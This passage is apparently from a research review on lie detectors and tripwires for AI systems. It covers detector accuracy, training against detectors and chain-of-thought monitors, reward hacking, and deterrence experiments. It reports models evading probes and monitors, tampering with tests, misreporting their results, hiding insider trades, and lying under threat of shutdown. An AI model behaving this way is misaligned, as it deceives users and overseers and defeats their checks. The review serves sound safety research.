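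Whether a model intends to deceive is even harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares some model behaviour to that of a dog that whines at the door because whining has previously got it into the garden. The dog misleads its owner, but it may have no idea what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be producing a conditioned response.

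Prompts can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. When Smith and colleagues had Gemini play a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, with a reason to hide a security breach from the president, it included stage directions about its posture in its answer, as if writing fiction. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think its belief had really changed. A test that compared this answer with Gemini's usual one would label it a lie.

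Detector scores, good or bad, are hard to interpret when the tested model's beliefs haven't been verified. Cooney and colleagues had another model review one Liars' Bench dataset, and it disputed 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would seem to catch only 66% of lies and to flag 13% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. A detector that had only learned the features behind the faulty labels could score higher than the perfect one.

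Verifying that a statement is a lie means showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can expose, and the scores may overstate how well detectors catch other lies.

The problem is smaller for the coding agent. If the agent has just read a log showing two failed tests, the conversation contains evidence of what it believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training data from falsehoods of this kind because anyone can check the labels, whereas checking a denial of a hidden goal requires knowledge of the particular model. An operator can therefore trust a detector's measured accuracy more for claims about test results than for claims about the agent's aims.

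### From scores to trips

Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can have very different error rates. A score of 0.82 could mean that a detector misses 18% of lies and flags 18% of honest statements. Among 1,000 reports with 50 lies, the tripwire would then stop 41 lies and 171 honest reports. A detector that catches 64% of lies and never flags an honest statement would also score 0.82, but it would be far better suited to an automatic stop.

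AUROC can mislead in a similar way. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the sessions with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

The table applies some of the best published rates to two situations, one where 5% of statements are lies and one where 0.1% are. The first row assumes equal error rates.

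| Detector and test | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Trips that are right, 5% lies | Trips that are right, 0.1% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge, trained models | 82% | 18% | 19% | 0.5% |
| *AgentDecept* probe, falsification | 56.8% | 2% | 60% | 3% |
| Best direction in Al Zami and colleagues | 47% | 1% | 71% | 4% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, cloud provider | 94% | 2% | 71% | 4% |
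| Apollo's probe, corrected, role-playing | 73.2% | 1% | 79% | 7% |

Under the last section's rule, if a false stop does as much harm as a missed lie, at least half of the statements the detector flags must be lies. If 5% of statements are lies, the detector's TPR must be at least 19 times its FPR, and every row in the table except the first meets this. If 0.1% are lies, the required ratio is 999, and the best in the table is 73. To reach 999, a detector that catches 90% of lies could flag no more than about 0.09% of honest statements.

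No detector in these studies comes near that standard, and most of the tests are too small to show whether one met it. The AI Security Institute's set for the gender secret has 80 control questions. A detector could judge 80 honest answers without a mistake and still have a false positive rate of almost 4%. Showing that the rate was below 0.09% would take more than 3,000 honest answers with no false positives.

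A less disruptive response can use a less accurate detector. If a review does a hundredth as much harm as a missed lie, the required ratio falls from 999 to about 10, so most of these detectors could usefully send reports to a reviewer. But the rates in the table apply only to the lies in each test. Al Zami and colleagues' 47% is the best result from six detectors on four models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. None of the 13 models from the AI Security Institute had been trained against the detectors, and Cooney and colleagues consider testing models trained that way an important next step.

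## What happens when models are trained against a lie detector

Training against a lie detector can produce an honest model or one that lies in nearly every answer but rarely triggers the detector. Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, got both outcomes from the same starting model, mostly by changing how many lies the detector flagged. The payoff model is consistent with either result, because reinforcement learning can reward an evasive lie only if the model being trained happens to produce one.

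### The DolusChat experiments

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations with an AI assistant that holds some awkward information. In one, the assistant runs a smartphone app, and its instructions record that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children on 1 September. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The dataset includes two prepared answers, one admitting the incident and one denying it. An answer counts as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it, so anyone who can see the assistant's instructions can check the label.

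The researchers used 5% of the data to train an activation probe and then ran it on the rest. They simulated the two kinds of reviewer described earlier, with the low-cost one judging the answers that the probe passes and the expensive one judging those it flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If R_t is the value of the truthful answer in a pair and R_d the value of the lie, the probability that the reviewers prefer the truth is

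exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d))

The truth therefore beats an undetected lie only 27% of the time, but it beats a detected lie 88% of the time. (The paper's text says that reviewers choose a detected lie in 5% of cases, but the formula gives 12%.)

A separate reward model learns from the labelled pairs to predict which answers reviewers prefer, and the assistant then trains on the reward model's scores. The probe isn't used in either step. It reads the activations of the original model, which training doesn't change, so the assistant can affect the probe's score only through the words it writes.

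### Learning from attempts and learning from fixed pairs

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of answers prepared in advance, so the model writes nothing during training. The algorithm makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

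With GRPO, the detector's TPR made an enormous difference. At TPRs below about 70% to 75%, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers. At TPRs above 90% they were mostly honest. DPO kept the rate of lying under 25% at realistic TPRs, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, without a sudden jump. The paper examines three of the trained models in detail, using 100 questions for each:

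| Training method | TPR of the detector used for labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, lied in about 22% of its answers, mostly when its instructions pushed it to or when the lie was trivial. Training with the 95% detector made it more honest, even though the low-cost reviewers preferred lies.

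Exploration probably explains much of the gap between the two methods. When a model writes its own answers during training, it can learn to produce more of the lies that the reward model scores highly. DPO instead uses fixed pairs, which give the model only one lie per question and no feedback on variations. The model can still learn from these pairs that reviewers prefer lies more often when the detector is weak, which would account for the gradual rise under DPO.

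However, a developer can't simply switch to DPO. Cundy and Gleave note that methods like GRPO consistently perform better in comparisons, and a coding agent learns much of its skill by attempting tasks and seeing which attempts succeed.

### Why the model must have found lies that the detector misses

The rewards show that the deceptive models weren't lying indiscriminately. If the detector flags a share p of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns on average

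2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, and indiscriminate lying earns more than that only if the probability of detection, p, is below one third. Such a lie earns an average of 0.29 at a true positive rate (TPR) of 57%, and −0.1 at 70%. A model that told ordinary DolusChat lies would have earned more by telling the truth at both settings, yet GRPO produced models that lied almost all the time. Training must have favoured lies that the detector was likely to miss, and these models' lies did evade the detector used for labelling with very high probability.

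The assistant is trained on the reward model's scores rather than directly on these rewards, but this hardly changes the conclusion. If the reward model couldn't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones, it would learn from their combined win rate. Lies would win 73% of comparisons when the detector missed them and 12% when it caught them, or about 73% − 61% × p overall, where p is the detector's true positive rate (TPR). They would win most comparisons only at TPRs below about 38%. At a TPR of 70%, they would win about 30%, and the reward model would learn to score truthful responses higher. Its scores could then steer the assistant towards lying only if it learned something about which lies the detector misses.

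In the payoff model, the assistant gains 1 from a lie and loses 3 if the lie is detected. If evasion doesn't itself reduce the payoff, an evasive lie has a higher expected payoff than the truth whenever the detector flags fewer than a third of such lies. This threshold doesn't depend on the TPR on ordinary lies, so the payoffs alone don't explain why training against a detector with a 95% TPR led to honesty.

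A better explanation is that the training data contained too few undetected lies to learn from. Of roughly 60,000 lies, a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 57% misses about 25,800, and one with a TPR of 95% misses about 3,000. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a second kind of reward model on the exact rewards, which made it better at recognising undetected lies. With this reward model, the detector needed a higher TPR before training produced honesty.

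This explanation is probably incomplete. At a TPR of 88%, the improved reward model recognised about 35% of undetected lies, and the assistant lied in about 25% of its answers. At a TPR of 70%, the reward model recognised 55%, and the assistant lied in about 90% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model alone could raise lying almost fourfold. Reinforcement learning may have amplified the difference, since each lie that scores well makes similar lies more common in the next round.

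The 95% model's honesty therefore depended on training not finding the remaining lies that would have increased its reward. Training might have found them with a longer run, a more accurate reward model or a more inventive assistant.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty lowers the model's reward as its behaviour drifts from that of a reference model. In DolusChat the reference was mostly honest, so systematic lying incurred a large penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of the assistant's answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and that rate fell steeply as the researchers strengthened the penalty. The penalty's strength mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. Under DPO, the penalty's strength made no significant difference.

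In the payoff model, a KL penalty increases c, the cost of evasion, because an unusual lie moves the model further from the reference than an ordinary honest answer. With the weakest penalties, the assistant's answers also became formulaic and degenerate, so a human reader might have noticed a problem before any detector flagged one.

The penalty keeps a model close to its reference model whether or not the reference is honest, and it restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the most capable models could accept a penalty strong enough to help, because reasoning models have been trained with weaker and weaker penalties.

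### Detectors compared with random checks

These experiments rely heavily on the expensive reviewer. At a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the scheme needs about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers, including those used to train the probe. A developer who used the same number of labels on randomly chosen answers would check about 45% of all answers and catch about 45% of the lies. That is above the one-third threshold, so random checks would also remove the incentive to lie indiscriminately, without giving the model a detector to learn to evade.

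This is an artefact of the dataset, in which half the answers are lies. If only 5% were lies, the same detector would flag about 5% of all answers. Reviewing 5% of answers at random would catch only about 5% of the lies, while the detector would still catch 80%. The case for a detector is therefore much stronger when lies are rare, but the experiments didn't test training with so few lies.

### Larger models

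FAR.AI tested the method on much larger models the following year. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its reference model.

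With the detector set to a true positive rate (TPR) of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. The 14% figure comes from a single training run. The trend was statistically robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% and above, but weaker at lower TPRs. Qwen's results were noisier throughout.

The researchers counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. This makes the models comparable, but the 14% may include some lies that the detector would have flagged at the training threshold. Even so, an operator who knew only that the detector caught 99% of lies in the original data would hardly expect one answer in seven to be an undetected lie after training.

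Model size had opposing effects on deception. When the lie detector's true positive rate was 80% or lower, larger reward models were better at learning the reviewers' preference for undetected lies, which should have made the assistants more deceptive. But the larger assistants also started reinforcement learning from more honest reference models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues separated the two influences statistically, the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the reference model's own rate of undetected lying had similar effects on the final model in most of their experiments. Part of the improvement with size therefore comes from larger models starting out more honest, and the trend might not hold for a large model that had already learned to lie before this training.

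DolusChat also differs from real work in ways that make the results hard to generalise. Every comparison pairs a lie with a truthful answer, whereas real reviewers mostly compare two honest answers of different quality. The dataset doesn't measure whether an answer solved the user's problem, so it can't show how much useful skill a model would lose if its developer trained it cautiously. Each lie contradicts something in the conversation, so the experiments provide little evidence about lies that depend on information only the model has, such as its own goals. Neither FAR.AI study included models that write out long reasoning or agents that learn by completing tasks.

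### When the detector's verdict is final

One variant of the FAR.AI method comes closer to a tripwire. It drops the expensive reviewer and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this would save 48,600 of the reviewer's labels, but it also penalises honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

An honest answer then earns 1 − 2f on average, where f is the false positive rate. If the detector flags half of all honest answers, honesty earns nothing, and an undetected lie earns 2 more than an honest answer, compared with 1 more if there were no false positives. The model can reduce this loss by learning to write honest answers that the detector passes, but that also teaches it what the detector responds to. Cundy and Gleave describe an extreme case in which the detector catches every lie but also flags many honest answers,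 so the best policy is to tell the truth in a way the detector doesn't flag.

In their first tests of the variant, the assistant was mostly honest at true positive rates (TPRs) of 80% to 90%, but lied more often again between 90% and 100%, where false positives became common. They called this result preliminary, and at a TPR of 95% it depended heavily on one of the trained models. The scaling study found no such rise. At TPRs of 90% and above, both the variant and the original method produced undetected lies in roughly 10% to 20% of answers. The variant did no worse even in an 8-billion-parameter model whose detector wrongly flagged about half of all honest answers.

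The low rate of lying is encouraging for automatic penalties, but neither study measured whether false positives made honest answers vaguer or less useful.

False positives can become very common when a detector is used on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a detector trained on DolusChat, set to catch 90% of lies, flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets and applied to DolusChat flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers from Llama, and one of them flagged 43% to 67% from Qwen. If 5% of Qwen's answers were lies, about 71% of flags would be correct with the detector trained on DolusChat, but only 10% with one that flagged 43% of honest answers.

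A lie detector can flag honest answers as lies just because they were written by a different model from those that wrote its training data. When set to catch a high proportion of lies, a detector trained on answers from other companies' models flagged more than half of the honest answers written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A developer who trains a model on its own answers therefore needs to train the detector on them too, which requires finding real lies among them.

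### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a chain-of-thought monitor. Coding agents had to make a set of tests pass and sometimes cheated by subverting the tests. They often stated their intention to cheat in their written reasoning, and GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, was good at spotting it. OpenAI then gave agents a lower reward whenever their reasoning set off the monitor.

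The penalised agents cheated less than agents trained without the penalty, and they completed more tasks honestly. But almost all of their remaining cheating went undetected. OpenAI published curves but not exact rates, so it's unclear how much of the drop in detected cheating came from agents working honestly.

The monitor read only the agents' reasoning, not their changes to the code. OpenAI chose this setup to isolate the effect of penalising reasoning, and says the hidden cheating was possible only because of it. A monitor that also compared the code changes with the task might have caught much of the cheating.

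The experiment is a poor guide to penalties for lies told to users, because the agent's reasoning wasn't what earned the reward. The agent could stop mentioning the cheat and still get the full reward for cheating, so it lost almost nothing by evading detection. When a coding agent falsely tells a developer that all tests pass, the statement itself is what deceives the developer. Rewording it to avoid the detector may make it less convincing, and the agent would then gain less from the lie.

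### Why discarding flagged answers doesn't solve the problem

Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, can still teach a model to evade a lie detector. The model never receives a low reward for setting off the detector, but the remaining answers include every lie the detector missed, and the model learns from those.

Take the eight reports on the failed login repair from the earlier example, of which two are honest and six are lies, and suppose the detector flags four of the lies. With the DolusChat rewards, the average for the group is 0.25. GRPO adjusts each report according to its distance from the average:

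| Type of report | Reward minus average, flagged lies penalised | Reward minus average, flagged lies discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| Undetected lie | +1.75 | +0.5 |
| Flagged lie | −1.25 | no effect |

The penalty makes honest reports more likely, but it increases the likelihood of undetected lies even more. If the developer instead discards the four flagged reports, their low scores no longer pull down the average. It rises to 1.5, above the honest reports' score, so the algorithm makes honest reports less likely. If the detector caught all six lies and the developer discarded them, only the two honest reports would remain. Both would score exactly the average, so the model would learn nothing from them.

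Discarding works somewhat better if the developer trains the model to imitate the outputs that pass the filter. In the example, the share of lies falls from 75% to 50%, but the detector missed all of the lies that remain. Honest reports pass the filter at a rate of 1 − f and evasive lies at a rate of 1 − q, so filtering shifts the balance from evasive lies to honesty only if the detector flags evasive lies more often than honest reports. Penalties have the same requirement in the payoff model.

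Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalising flagged answers with discarding them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems where it could score full marks by tampering with the tests. They ran each version ten times, using either an activation probe or a language-model judge as the monitor. With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. Discarding flagged answers, unlike penalising them, kept the probe reliable, but cheating still emerged. Discarding brought no benefit when the judge was the monitor.

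The kind of errors a monitor made mattered more than its initial accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts, so that the mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards in the experiment help to explain this. A successful cheat earned 3.5, minus a penalty of 3 if the monitor caught it. If the monitor caught 90% of cheats, cheating earned 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25 because the model could solve only about 35% of the problems. Cheating therefore earns more once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheats. A real monitor's success rate can fall from 90% to far below 75% during training, whereas that of a monitor with random errors stays at 90%.

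Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also damaged the probe's readings more. Weak penalties did not stop the cheating at all. In 40% of runs with the strongest penalty, the model ended up returning only incorrect programs. Easier problems also reduced cheating, by making honest work more rewarding. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

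Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors for two other tasks. In one, the model wrote biographies and could score higher by inventing facts. A simple judge did not reduce fabrication, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, reduced it by 86 percentage points. An improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. All these results come from a 4-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, and Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways.

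### When there is less to gain from a false statement

Some training against probes has gone well. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct doubtful claims in its own writing, using probes to reward good corrections. The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Most of that reduction came from using probes to flag doubtful claims and inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points.

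The model didn't achieve this by saying less, since it made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probes, though they think further training might change this.

Two features of the design probably helped. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, as in the FAR.AI studies, and the training did not reward claims for being false. The DolusChat reviewers preferred undetected lies, so the assistant could gain by evading the detector. Gemma's false claims, by contrast, were mostly errors, and it lost nothing by correcting them.

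A model can also be rewarded for a false statement because nobody can check it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and received a reward r if the input worked. A model that answered "correct" received a reward b without any check, since no test can prove that a program has no bugs. It therefore received b even when the program was buggy.

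Suppose the reward is r for a proven bug and b for an unchecked "correct", and the model's inputs prove the bug a share p of the time. Looking for the bug then earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest if pr is greater than b. One model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 36% higher than for an unchecked "correct". Across programming, logic and arithmetic tasks, no run with pr above b ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Some runs with pr slightly below b also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding evidence before bluffing became the norm.

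When pr was three times b, both programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards admissions of failure too heavily may likewise get an agent that reports nonexistent faults. In the logic task, starting with a high reward and reducing it once the model had improved worked better. At a final ratio of 0.92, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while those trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before some partly recovered.

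In one version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training, and it could still read the correct answer from the model after the model had learned to bluff. The reward didn't depend on the probe, so training didn't select for changes that would make the probe fail.

### Detectors kept out of training

Once a developer has trained a model against a detector, a low score from that detector is weak evidence of honesty. FAR.AI could measure whether training had made the model honest only because each DolusChat conversation contains the facts. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those facts, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Without such facts, a developer needs another detector that has had no influence on training.

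MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives the example of a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model, one that shares human aims, only 10% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. If the developer penalises models for failing the test during training, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, MacDermott expects the share of aligned models to stay at about 10%. If the developer instead applies the test once, after training, and discards any model that fails before trying a new idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned.

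Discarding whole models differs from discarding single answers, because the test doesn't influence the next model's training. It is also expensive, since only 18% of models would pass and the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

The prediction for penalties depends on training always finding the small change that lets a model pass the test. FAR.AI's results show that it sometimes doesn't, since the assistant trained with the 95% detector lied less than the original model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a test spoils it as a measure but may still produce better models. If the penalty raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than with MacDermott's final test, even if the test became useless because every model passed it.

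How much training against a probe reduces its reliability may depend on which model's activations it reads. In the FAR.AI and Goodfire studies, the probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model could not avoid detection just by changing its own activations. The scaling study also fitted new probes to the trained models and found about the same rate of undetected lies. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the probe read the activations of the model being trained, and penalties made the probe less reliable. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It matters for tripwires on models in use, because they would normally read those models' own activations.

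In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) expects that developers could usually fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. Nanda thinks refitting the probe every hundred steps would be more dangerous, because it would push the model towards activations that no probe can read. Nanda wants more research on training with model internals and notes that no lie detector is yet trustworthy enough to serve as the final test. A commenter replies that if bad behaviour disappears after training against a model's internal activity, the obvious possibility is that the model now hides it there too. The commenter adds that developers will tend to use a method unless someone has shown that it causes such hiding.

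Keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards. Wong and colleagues tested models that had been trained against one judge. That judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges from other companies, which were not used in the training, had fallen by 30% to 34%. All four judges were language models given the same instructions, and they apparently shared weaknesses. A detector held in reserve, like one used alongside others, is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as a rerun of the tests.

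## What models do when told of consequences or rewarded for admitting faults

A warning can change what a model does without any training, as one added sentence did in Ghosh's experiment. But expecting consequences doesn't always make a model more honest. In experiments, telling models that someone will check their work restrains some and has no effect on others, and threatening to shut a model down for failing can make it lie more. Rewarding models for admitting their faults has worked better, but only under conditions that a tripwire would change.

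### The simulated trading job

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. To put the model under pressure, they had its manager write that the firm needed better results, made its search for low- and medium-risk trades fail, and had a colleague predict a downturn. Another employee then gave it confidential information that would make a trade very profitable, such as news of a coming merger. The model knew that trading on this information wasn't allowed.

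GPT-4 made the insider trade and hid the reason from its managers about 75% of the time, according to Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure*. After lying, it stuck to the lie about 90% of the time. Manabat (2026) points out in *Artificial Insider* that, in its private reasoning, the model usually identified the trade as illegal and weighed the risks.

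The researchers then varied the pressure, the instructions and the risk of getting caught. No version eliminated either the trading or the deception, even when the instructions strongly discouraged lying. This shows only that the warnings didn't stop misconduct completely, and they could still have reduced the lying by half.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 lied in order to gain something. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) notes that the prompt supplied the trader's role and objective, and that changing the instructions substantially changed how often the model traded. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deception. Threatening to shut this program down would not change its behaviour,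 because the consequences have no effect on the coin tosses.

Shkolnikov suggests comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that happened and admitting to one that didn't. Only the denial protects the trader's gains, so a model that favours it much more strongly is probably responding to that advantage. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, some behaviour that looked deceptive was not explained by any such advantage. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew altered the model's preference for deceiving them, which is the kind of sensitivity a deterrent depends on.

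### Telling coding agents that someone will check

Current models differ greatly in how they respond to a warning. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests. One of the five contradicted the specification, so a correct program would fail it. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also said that work would be accepted only if it passed every test. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote a program that satisfied the faulty one. In half the runs, they also warned the agents that a human auditor would review every file change.

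| Model | Cheated, no auditor | Cheated, auditor | Cheating runs with a clear explanation in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | none cheated |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The notice more than halved Kimi's cheating and reduced GPT-5.6's by 22 percentage points, but had little or no effect on the other three models that cheated. Ozer and Nti had planned to test five models together and added Kimi and Gemini later. Across the three of the original five that cheated, the cheating rate fell from 77% to 69%, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Ozer and Nti treat the differences between individual models as exploratory.

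DeepSeek and Qwen did take the auditor into account. The share of cheating runs that included reasoning about detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. But Qwen sometimes prepared a justification instead of cheating less. In one run, it changed a test and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why.

The models' earlier answers about cheating poorly predicted what they did. In a questionnaire, DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to cite fear of being caught as a reason for refusing shortcuts, yet the auditor didn't deter them. GPT-5.6 refused the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but then cheated in 86% of the programming runs. When it explained its refusals, it mostly gave moral reasons. An operator therefore can't find out by asking a model whether a tripwire will deter it.

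A clearer instruction reduced cheating far more than the auditor did. Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 runs, whereas the five that had cheated before did so in 88% of the comparable runs. Ghosh also found that a plain instruction reduced cheating more than the notice of a reviewer. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models could follow the rule once they knew whether the specification or the test took priority. The guidance may have worked partly because it removed the agents' reason to expect that an honest report would count as failure.

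The cheating runs also show that a lie detector might miss much of the deception. An agent that has adapted its program to a faulty test can truthfully report that "all tests pass" and still deceive by omitting the conflict between the test and the specification. Two AI judges agreed that only 30% of the 467 cheating runs ended with a clear explanation of this conflict. In 22%, the report said or implied that the program followed the specification when it didn't. A lie detector could catch those reports, but many of the others contained no false statement.

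An auditor's notice makes detection seem more likely. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of making it seem less likely, along with several other influences, on nine recent models. It used 1,532 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differed only in whether the instructions gave the agent an inducement to deceive. In some pairs the inducement was weak checking. For example, an agent might learn that a system verifies only that an attachment is complete and otherwise accepts whatever review status the agent enters. In tasks where agents had to use tools and report the results, weak checking increased deception in every model.

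Deception under inducement was also less common where checking was easy. It averaged 37% in coding tasks, which came with tests that anyone could run, and 87% in long assignments where the agent had to keep correcting its earlier records. Xu and colleagues suggest that easier checking may explain the difference, but the tasks differed in many other ways. Their results also don't reliably predict how models behave in other tests. Claude Opus 5 behaved deceptively in 20% of their coding tasks without an inducement and 64% with one, whereas the newer Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's tests.

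### Threats for failing

A tripwire threatens a model with punishment for lying, but most experiments with threats test punishment for failure, which a lie can help the model avoid.

In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models played games with human users under different stakes. None lied when the instructions mentioned no consequences, and lying was rare when the instructions only defined what counted as losing. When threatened with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 26.7% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%. GPT-4o never lied.

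Other experiments have found weaker effects. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, the three models that cheated in the main experiment had a cheating rate of 67% under a threat of shutdown and 68% without any pressure. Telling the models that they had failed repeatedly and been criticised raised the rate to 86%. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may recognise an explicit threat of replacement as a test, whereas criticism seems like an ordinary part of work.

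In Xu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, threatened consequences such as failure or replacement after a missed deadline increased deception in all nine models. But these threats had the smallest effect of any inducement on seven of the models, while promised benefits, such as a higher ranking, had the largest effect on eight. If models generally respond more to gains than to losses, an operator may prevent more false reports by reducing the reward for them than by threatening the agent that writes them.

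Xu and colleagues also combined inducements in tests of Claude Opus 5. When they only promised a benefit, the model deceived in 58.7% of runs and refused the task in 24.2%. When they added pressure, conflicting goals and weak checking, deception fell to 19.3% but refusals rose to 57%. They think the combination made the invitation to deceive more obvious.

An operator can unintentionally threaten to punish failure. Suppose the coding agent's instructions say that the operator will shut down any agent that lies or does unsatisfactory work. When two tests fail, the agent has a reason to lie, as the unaligned system does in the shutdown game, even though the warning also covers lying. The operator can avoid this by stating, as Ozer and Nti did, that an honest report of failure is acceptable.

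### Punishment by other agents

Some experiments let AI agents punish one another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents received 20 tokens each per round and decided how many to give to a shared pool. The pool grew by 60% before the agents divided it equally. Each agent did best by keeping its tokens, even though the group did best if everyone gave. A manager could see every contribution and spend tokens to fine those who gave too little.

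Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of its turns when alone with copies of itself, and in every turn once a manager could punish it. Qwen Plus went from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of its turns. But 13% to 33% of Qwen's promises were still false; the researchers counted a promise as false if the agent gave much less than it said it would. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that governance can change what agents do without changing whether they lie about it.

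That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The manager could see how much each agent had contributed, but had no special duty to punish broken promises. An agent that broke a promise may also have intended to keep it when making it. The result does show that punishing bad conduct won't necessarily make an agent honest about it. Most models also broke more promises when the punishment was anonymous.

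Punishment also fails to deter an agent whose instructions give it no reason to avoid sanctions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The paper suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on the consequences it faces. Anchor is an extreme case, but an ordinary coding agent told to finish the job at all costs might treat a sanction as another obstacle.

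Penalties that build up gradually may work better than those that apply only past a threshold. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested ways of lowering the reputation of AI merchants that made false claims about their goods. A rule that lowered reputation for every complaint above a tolerated level restrained a dishonest merchant better than one that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold, since the threshold rule let the merchant keep making sales between penalties. A tripwire is a threshold rule, so it has the same weakness if an agent can profit from lies that each fall just short of triggering it.

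### Whether models try to avoid shutdown

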